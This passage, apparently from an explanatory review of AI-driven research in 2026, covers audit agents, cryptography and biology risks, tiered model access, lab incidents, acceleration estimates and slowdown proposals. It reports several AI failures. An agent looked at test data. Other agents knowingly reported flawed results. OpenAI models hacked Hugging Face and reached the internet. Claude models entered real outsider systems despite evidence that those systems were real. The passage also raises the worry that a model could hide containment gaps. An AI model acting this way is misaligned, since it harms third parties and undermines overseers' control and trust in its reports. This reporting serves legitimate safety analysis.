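3. The system saves a checkpoint for every question, with the answer and the exact state of the code.
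4. Before choosing the next hypothesis, the scientist can question an audit agent, which did not take part in the research and can read all the checkpoints. It can trace a claim to its evidence, rerun an analysis or check what would have happened under a different assumption.

If the audit reveals a serious mistake, the scientist can resume from an earlier checkpoint. During development, audit agents found that the system had looked at test data while building a model. Queen and colleagues identified the round where this happened, went back to the checkpoint before it, tightened the sandbox and repeated the work. In the runs described earlier where agents noticed a critical flaw in their own work and reported the result anyway, nobody outside the run could go back and correct the work this way.

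Queen and colleagues report that scientists with audit agents found 14 times as many valid errors as scientists who reviewed the work by hand. In a test with planted errors, people with an audit agent reported findings that matched those errors at nine times the rate of people who had only the paper and the code. An audit agent working alone had an F1 score of 96.5% on planted errors, and F1 is high only if the auditor finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms.

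The ratios are large partly because manual review did badly. A rate can't exceed 100%, so when one rate is nine times another, the lower one is at most 11%. The ratio also doesn't measure how many errors both groups missed. In the test with planted errors, the audit agent could read the full record of the research, while the other group had only the paper and code. Some of the advantage may come from the record rather than the agent.

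Planted errors are also limited in kind, because researchers can only plant errors they know how to recognise, such as a number that doesn't match the code. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about mistakes that experts would not recognise even if someone pointed them out, such as trusting an honesty test that doesn't measure honesty. DiscoveryAgent is good evidence that agents can help people catch errors of execution, which are common enough to make this valuable. It is still unclear whether agents can help as much with errors of judgment.

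### Alien science

All these methods depend on a person being able to understand the problem once an agent has explained it. Automated researchers are useful partly because they try ideas that people would not have considered. Anthropic says it can still interpret what its agents did and why, but that over time their ideas could become much harder to verify, or go wrong in ways that people can't detect, resulting in what it calls an "alien science".

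A strange finding is a problem only when there is no independent test of it. Doctors can use a drug that works in trials even if nobody knows why, and a proof checker can certify a proof that no mathematician has understood. But if someone argued that a very capable model would behave well in situations nobody can safely stage, people could test that argument only by following its reasoning.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest one way to delay this. An agent would periodically design and carry out a few new studies that capture what a collection of thousands has established. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the originals. More accurate predictions would indicate a better condensed version, and people could then check the few new studies thoroughly instead of reading thousands. Nobody has yet shown that this works for research on AI safety. The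 method would also preserve any mistake that runs through the whole collection, because leaving it out would make the predictions of the original conclusions less accurate.

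## Dangerous findings and accidents during agent research

A result, such as a new way to break encryption, can pass every check and still be dangerous to publish. Agents can also do damage while they work, because they need to run code, use a lot of computing power and often connect to the internet. In 2026 AI companies restricted or interrupted some of their own research for both reasons.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

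Cryptography protects messages and payments with mathematical problems meant to be too hard for an attacker to solve. Cryptographers test whether a method is safe by attacking it, and they trust it largely because experts have repeatedly failed to break it.

Models are now good at finding cryptographic weaknesses. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks that affected no system in use, so publishing them carried little risk. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought the timing could not be better. Organisations are already replacing older methods with post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, and a flaw in a new method does less harm if it is found before everyone has adopted the method. Green made an exception for the possibility that AI undermines all the hard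 problems cryptographers rely on.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had already told the US government. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat. The official US post-quantum standards use different mathematics and do not have these weaknesses.

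On 2 December, the US bodies that handle cyber policy (ONCD), code-breaking (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity (CISA) announced that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Ollie Whitehouse, the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). Outside cryptographers can't check these assessments because nobody has publicly named the affected methods.

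The companies have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and kept their methods secret. They are also adding safeguards so that their models don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These measures give defenders time to replace that cryptography, and both companies plan to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027. Replacing it won't protect encrypted data that attackers have already copied, because they can keep the data until they have a way to read it.

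Secrecy also had drawbacks. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes a confusing week in which Anthropic also published separate, theoretical results about post-quantum methods. With few details available, people speculated online that banks might be vulnerable within days or weeks. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

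### The reported pause

The US National Security Agency (NSA) may also have tried to slow the research itself. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed people who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. They said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November.

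VandeHei (2026) gives a similar account in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* but is unsure whether every company complied. The companies had reportedly told the government that they had not broken encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

Several news organisations, relying on unnamed sources, have reported a pause. The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The companies' joint statement neither announced nor denied a pause, and it is still unclear exactly what the agency asked for.

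Reuters' sources also said the NSA was considering longer-lasting rules. Under these rules, people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, commercial users would be less able to search for weaknesses, and the agency would see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how companies conduct such work and who sees the results.

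Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, separates two things that a pause combines. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, because their operators need time to respond. She opposes slowing the discoveries themselves. Cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open attempts to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay in one country or a few laboratories. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.)

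The timing supports her argument. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. The two companies' migration could take almost seven months from their announcement, and most organisations will probably take longer to migrate. A foreign laboratory might therefore reach the same ability before the two companies finish. The laboratory would still have to look in the right place, since similar general ability does not guarantee the same discovery.

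Theft is the main difficulty for Goldwasser's position. Keeping a discovery secret while continuing the research works only if the laboratory can keep the secret. If it can't, each new finding could save an attacker months of work. A pause reduces that risk, but it leaves existing weaknesses in place and may delay the discovery of others that defenders need to know about.

Critics also doubt that the government should control the research. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption system whose keys government agencies would have held. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the government eventually abandoned the plan. Castro also cites a key-generation standard that the NSA had secretly influenced and the US standards agency later withdrew. The NSA both protects American systems and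 breaks foreign codes, so if it saw every discovery first, it would sometimes have a reason to leave a weakness unfixed.

The security researcher Christopher Soghoian expects the restrictions to fail because foreign companies could do the same work. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. The rules could also exclude many of the people best able to help. One of Reuters' sources said the government might classify work by some non-American cryptographers and then forbid them to read it.

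### Does AI help novices in a biology laboratory?

General-purpose models such as GPT-6 can already help design proteins, but a dangerous biological design usually can't hurt anyone until someone makes it. Researchers have therefore tested whether AI can give beginners the practical skills this requires.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the most direct test, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran between June and August 2025. They randomly divided 153 novices into two groups, one that could use language models and one that could use only the internet. Both groups attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

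Only about four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but no difference was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without.

The trial was too small to show reliably whether AI helped. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only about one time in four. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (more than a doubling). The AI group also tended to get further through the tasks, which suggests that the models helped somewhat.

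AI makes a much larger difference when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and on three of four benchmarks they did better than experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

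The contrast fits the earlier evidence that written protocols leave out much of what a laboratory worker needs to know. A beginner can perform a step badly even when a model has explained it correctly. But both studies used models that are now well out of date, and newer ones may be better at working out what went wrong in the laboratory. The laboratory trial therefore offers little reassurance about current models.

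About 90% of the people in the computer study reported little difficulty getting information that could also serve a harmful purpose, despite safeguards.

### Two versions of the same model

Making every model refuse more questions would obstruct a great deal of ordinary science. Suppose a model receives a million biology questions, 100 of them from people planning harm. A filter that blocks 95% of the harmful questions and 1% of the rest would block 95 harmful questions and 9,999 legitimate ones, so about 99% of the blocked questions would be legitimate.

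Tiered access can reduce the amount of legitimate research that safeguards block. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Once Anthropic has approved many of the legitimate specialists, it can keep the safeguards strict for everyone else without blocking as much of the specialists' work.

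Similarly, OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and initially limited the most powerful of those abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Restricting access to models mainly hurts researchers outside established organisations. A hospital's research department can apply for access and wait, but a student or independent researcher may have no organisation to apply through. A public model may now refuse to help a cryptographer test a new design, because the test involves attacking the design.

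Restrictions can also distort research on the models themselves. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. An evaluator who didn't notice the switch would have underestimated what Fable 5 could do. Similar limits that applied to AI research kept the shadow evaluation from testing Fable 5 properly.

Tiered access also depends on how well Anthropic judges applicants. An approved organisation could still have a malicious employee or a stolen password. Soghoian's objection applies here too, since a determined user could switch to another developer's model with weaker safeguards. If such models are only a few months behind, tiered access mostly delays misuse, which helps only if defenders use the extra time.

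### OpenAI's September pause

AI agents can cause accidents even when no user is malicious. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

In September another OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, it described the rules it now follows:

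- Its most advanced models have no live internet access during training.
- Its strongest models continually test the barriers that contain them, so that people can fix any gaps.
- A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
- Staff must make a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the model's risks are acceptable.
- A review takes place before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

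The ban on internet access gives the most direct protection, because a model can't damage outside systems it can't reach. But it makes training less realistic. An agent that will later search the web and install software has to practise on stored copies, which soon go out of date and can't reproduce every online service. The ban also doesn't cover the research agents that scientists use after release, many of which need the internet.

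The 35-second limit applies only after someone gives the order to halt, and OpenAI says it was slow to react in the Hugging Face case. A halt also can't undo anything the model has already done to another company's computers.

Using models to test the barriers will probably reveal many gaps that people would miss, but only if the models report what they find. A misaligned model might hide a gap it could use, so OpenAI still needs tests that don't depend on the model's honesty.

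Some critics think the problem extends beyond particular rules. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. Robinson left before the company published the new rules, so his criticism was not about them. But OpenAI wrote the rules and largely enforces them itself, and outsiders have little way to tell whether it would stop again if a pause meant losing more than 11 days of training.

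### Models that thought the targets were simulated

Anthropic's accidents happened during cybersecurity tests, in which a model tries to break into practice systems so its developer can measure how dangerous it is. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, the company disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real systems belonging to outsiders. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but the tests were misconfigured and had internet access.

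The configuration error made it possible for the models to reach real systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models carried on after seeing evidence that their surroundings were real, giving it too little weight and pursuing their tasks recklessly. It classed this behaviour as misaligned but found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Those cases do not include a separate incident reported by British government testers.

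The models were acting on instructions and had been told that nothing was real. This arguably makes them less to blame, as a person usually is when an employer gives them false assurances, but it doesn't make the behaviour safe. If a model thinks there is a 5% chance that a system is real, stopping to ask causes only a short delay, while carrying on has a 5% chance of harming a stranger.

Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents with their own models, so the problem is not specific to Anthropic. The incidents may partly result from how developers test models. Auditors deliberately make their scenarios hard to tell from reality, so a model that has seen many convincing simulations has some reason to assume that a real company's network is another simulation.

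Disconnecting these tests from the internet would prevent most accidents of this kind. It would also make the tests less informative, since real attackers use online information and services. Developers can keep some of that realism by allowing connections only to a short list of approved systems, though the list takes work to maintain and someone can misconfigure it too.

Telling the model to stay within the list helps, but it is a poor substitute for the block. In BAITBENCH, an explicit rule against shortcuts made only a small difference, though current models may follow such rules more reliably. But Anthropic's models ignored evidence in front of them while pursuing a goal, and a model doing this could also misjudge whether a system is on the list.

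## Whether research is getting faster

When research moves quickly, a pause holds back more progress but also gives safety work more time. The speed of research is hard to measure. Researchers count papers, citations or benchmark points, and all of these can rise without anyone learning much more about the world.

### Scientists who use AI publish more

Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, which *Nature* published in January 2026. The papers date from 1980 to 2025 and cover six natural sciences, including biology and geology. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. They also became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

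Because the researchers couldn't ask millions of scientists what tools they used, they trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise AI-assisted research from a paper's title and abstract, using papers from AI journals and conferences as examples. Twelve experts labelled 1,320 papers to test the model, which had an F1 score of 0.875. It flagged about 311,000 papers, or 0.75% of the total. A biologist who had a chatbot write the analysis code but didn't mention it in the abstract would count as a non-user.

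The threefold gap is probably much larger than AI's real effect. Groups with money, data and good programmers can adopt AI more easily, and they would publish more even without it. The gap remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't establish cause. When following careers, they also classed anyone who had published an AI-assisted paper as an AI user, which made prolific scientists more likely to count as users. If every paper had a 0.75% chance of involving AI, a scientist with 30 papers would have a 20% chance of counting as a user, and one with three papers would have about a 2% chance.

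AI-assisted papers also covered a narrower range of topics than other papers. The researchers converted papers into vectors that represent their subject, took samples of equal size and measured how widely each sample spread. The spread was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, apparently because AI use is concentrated in areas with plentiful data. Since AI papers are under 1% of the total, they can't have narrowed science as a whole by anything like 4.63%.

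AI can also widen research by supplying missing data. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, did this for proteins whose structures nobody had worked out. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on those proteins rose by 15 to 40% relative to proteins with known structures. They found no such shift in early drug development so far.

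Most of the AI in the *Nature* study is much older than agents. Common methods include support vector machines, which sort data into categories. The authors call their results for language models preliminary. Agents that write their own code might help scientists who lack programmers, which would change who benefits. But research might still concentrate where data is plentiful, since four of the five questions that Fujimura's agents chose relied on the same kind of satellite data.

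Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) provides more recent evidence from a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March. While 81% had tried AI in their research, only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. The latter share was 39% among economists and 4% among education researchers. Over the previous six months, agent users had posted about 75% more working papers than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage, and started about 10% more projects. They had not submitted more papers to journals.

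Journal submissions may take longer to rise, or agents may help more with starting a paper than with perfecting it. But the users may also have been more productive before they adopted agents. Discussion of coding agents increased sharply only in late December 2025, so many users probably did much of the six months' work without them. The respondents reported their own output, and Anthropic had recruited them by offering access to its product. A randomised trial is under way.

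### Timing people at work

A randomised trial avoids the bias that arises when people choose for themselves whether to use AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran one with experienced open-source programmers in early 2025 and found that AI tools made them 20% slower, although they believed the tools had made them faster.

Those tools are long out of date, and METR's attempt to repeat the trial failed. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The trial therefore probably missed the people who benefited most, which would make AI look less useful than it was. Other programmers ran several agents at once, so METR could no longer tell how long each task had taken.

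METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the first problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to make a script for training a model run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because both groups used AI, the gain over working without it could be larger. The task also had a clear score, and participants didn't have to decide what to study, which makes it one of the easier parts of research to accelerate.

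AI companies collect broader figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks agent use, the number of experiments, the lines of code changed and a capability index. The index is the most useful of these, because an agent can raise the number of experiments by running badly designed ones.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

In October 2026 Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end speedup in its AI research. Its safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), also says that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, and Google credited the higher score to more computing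 power and organisational investment.

The following month the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are compatible. Google released more models between them, and AI can contribute a great deal even when progress is no faster than before, if progress would have slowed without it. But the October finding is based on measurements of the whole process, while Kavukcuoglu's November statement is an executive's remark in an interview.

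METR reached a different conclusion about Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

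The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it.

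METR based its conclusions mostly on other evidence, and Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers speed up their work. That is a fair reason to withhold them, but outsiders now have to trust METR's judgment on the most important points, including its view of what caused the acceleration. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

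### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI published a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts unseen text before post-training. For each token, the model assigns a probability to the one that comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln(probability). A model that always gives the right token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 60% has a loss of 0.51. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that pretraining loss is the key to understanding progress in AI.

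In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token grew about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

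The earlier rate of progress at OpenAI was unusually low, so its research has not become seven times faster. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little in loss. OpenAI was making most of its progress in post-training at the time. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and benefited all at once from two years of ordinary human research and unused computing power. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. This explanation fits the timing well without assuming that AI sped up the research.

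The measurements are also uncertain. OpenAI tested the models on a small sample of its own code, so training on more code could lower the loss without an equal gain elsewhere. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it's unclear whether the figures correct for this.

Loss also leaves out the effects of post-training, which can be very large. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). Broader capability indices do not show the sharp break seen in the loss figures. METR hypothesises that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers (summarised in Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). The loss figures are good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved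 quickly in 2026, but weak evidence that AI caused the improvement.

### What a doubling would require

The formula for the speed-up of a whole project, 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s), helps to explain how AI could write most of Google's code without a visible acceleration. Suppose programming takes a quarter of a research team's time (p = 0.25) and agents make it five times faster (s = 5). The speed-up is then 1 / (0.75 + 0.05) = 1.25, which could easily be too small to distinguish from noise in a capability index.

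To double the speed of research, agents would have to take over at least half of the original work, even if they did it instantly. If they did it ten times faster, they would have to take over 56%.

The true requirement at Anthropic may be even higher. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that a model's capabilities depend on both better algorithms and more training compute. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment.) Suppose algorithms and compute used to contribute equally, and compute keeps growing at its old rate. Algorithmic progress must then become three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed, since (1 + 3) / 2 = 2. If agents do their share of the work ten times faster, they would need to have taken over 74% of algorithmic research.

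Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers work about ten times as fast as they would without AI, though this is very uncertain. The company's staff informally put the figure at about 12 times. Their estimate is weak support for Cotra's, because the programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI was helping when it was slowing them down.

### Could AI research accelerate itself?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement strictly, as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without people. Anthropic says this has not happened and is not inevitable. But progress could become self-reinforcing well before then, if better models speed up research and faster research produces better models sooner.

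Whether that continues depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose each generation of models makes research r times as fast, but the next generation takes d times as much work, because researchers have already made the easy improvements. Then:

time for the next generation = time for the last one × d / r

If the last generation took 12 months, then with r = 1.5 and d = 1.2 the next three take 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months. If d is 2 instead, the next two take 16 and 21 months, even though AI is helping just as much. One year of faster progress therefore doesn't show that the next will be faster still. The speedup in the first case also can't continue forever, because the formula would fit infinitely many generations into four years.

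Experiments are another limit. Researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and an agent that thinks faster doesn't get more chips. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. (He is Anthropic's chief science officer.)

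How tight this limit is depends on whether thought can replace experiments. The speed-up formula assumes that it can't. If half of a project's time goes on experiments that take as long as before, no amount of extra thinking can more than double the speed. Cotra instead uses a standard economic model in which progress is proportional to √(labour × compute). In this model, researchers with more time to think can choose better experiments or run smaller ones. The two assumptions give similar answers at first and then diverge:

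| How much faster the human part of the work goes | Thought can't replace experiments | Thought can partly replace them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.6 times the overall speed | 2 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 |

Neither assumption is fully realistic. A good researcher can sometimes predict that an experiment will fail, but some effects appear only in large training runs, and researchers can't predict those just by thinking carefully.

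Some of the work also still needs people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen of Epoch AI concludes that it can't, based on early evidence from a new test, InnovationEval. The shadow evaluation suggests one reason, since its agents were good at engineering but poor at deciding what evidence they needed. People may remain a bottleneck as long as they make those decisions. If so, a small improvement in the agents' judgment could remove a large delay.

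### Forecasts of automated AI research

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026. Its forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate, presumably METR's for Anthropic, that AI is already speeding up one company's research.

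The researcher Ege Erdil expects this to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion (rapid, self-reinforcing progress) would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

Comparing 2027 with 2040 would be misleading, because replacing AI researchers is a much narrower achievement than automating everything. The closest comparison is between a 35–65% chance before 2028 and a 20% chance before 2029. These forecasts differ widely, but under both the outcome is a serious possibility within a few years.

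The main disagreement is over whether the present acceleration will compound. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil doubted that software research alone could lead to explosive progress, because it also needs computing power for experiments. His view is close to the middle column of the table above, where 100 times as much thinking produces only a doubling. A forecast for 2027 depends on something closer to the right-hand column, and on gains in well-specified tasks carrying over to open-ended research. If Anthropic's progress goes from twice to four times its old rate while compute grows as before, Erdil's view will be much harder to defend. If progress stays near twice the old rate, forecasts with shorter timelines will look too confident.

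Recent surprises favour the shorter forecasts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR also saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which is the evidence most relevant to the dispute.

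### Why alignment could fall behind

Bowkis and colleagues expect capability research to speed up more than alignment research, because it gets quicker and clearer feedback. That imbalance would make faster research more worrying than if both sped up equally.

If agents can do 80% of capability research ten times faster, but only 40% of alignment research at that speed, the speed-up formula gives an overall speed-up of 3.6 times for capability research and 1.6 times for alignment research. After one calendar year, developers would have models that used to take more than three and a half years to build, but only about a year and a half's worth of new alignment research.

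The real shares are unknown. Developers can partly close the gap by building better benchmarks for alignment. Anthropic's agents have already reduced alignment failures that have good benchmarks, so better benchmarks would let agents do more alignment work. Developers could also give safety researchers a larger share of their computing power. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

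More alignment research wouldn't fully solve the problem, because some checks take calendar time. Developers learn about rare failures by watching a model in use for months, and governments need time to respond. If a new model arrives every few weeks, people may have to approve it before they understand the previous one.

### Proposals to slow down

Pachocki proposes that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models reached a certain milestone. Chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research.

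A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on training compute because companies keep finding ways to train better models with the same compute. But Kaplan warns that it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. Companies would have an incentive to push that stage harder, and it has alignment problems of its own. They could also look for better training methods while they waited, then move ahead quickly once the limit rose. Loss figures from different companies are also hard to compare because each company splits text into tokens differently.

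In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent systems and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It has not become law. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (*Reason*, November 2026) argues that the original bill is far too broad.

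The narrower ban is similarly hard to define. Under Kavukcuoglu's definition, recursive self-improvement already happens whenever an agent helps debug its successor's training, so a ban would stop ordinary programming work. Under Anthropic's strict definition, the ban would cover nothing that exists today, and a company could avoid it by keeping one person nominally in charge. A broad ban would also stop useful safety research, such as the experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 helped align an early version of a stronger model.

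Critics of a slowdown also point to foreign competition, as critics of the cryptography restrictions did. That is a good argument against a long pause by one country, but not against an agreement that includes China. A slowdown would also delay new medicines and other discoveries. But a ban that proves unnecessary can be lifted, while a loss of control over AI might be permanent.

Any of these limits would need outsiders who can tell when a company has reached it. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as before, with AI as a plausible cause. In August 2026 the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that it had exceeded two overall. METR calculated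 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.
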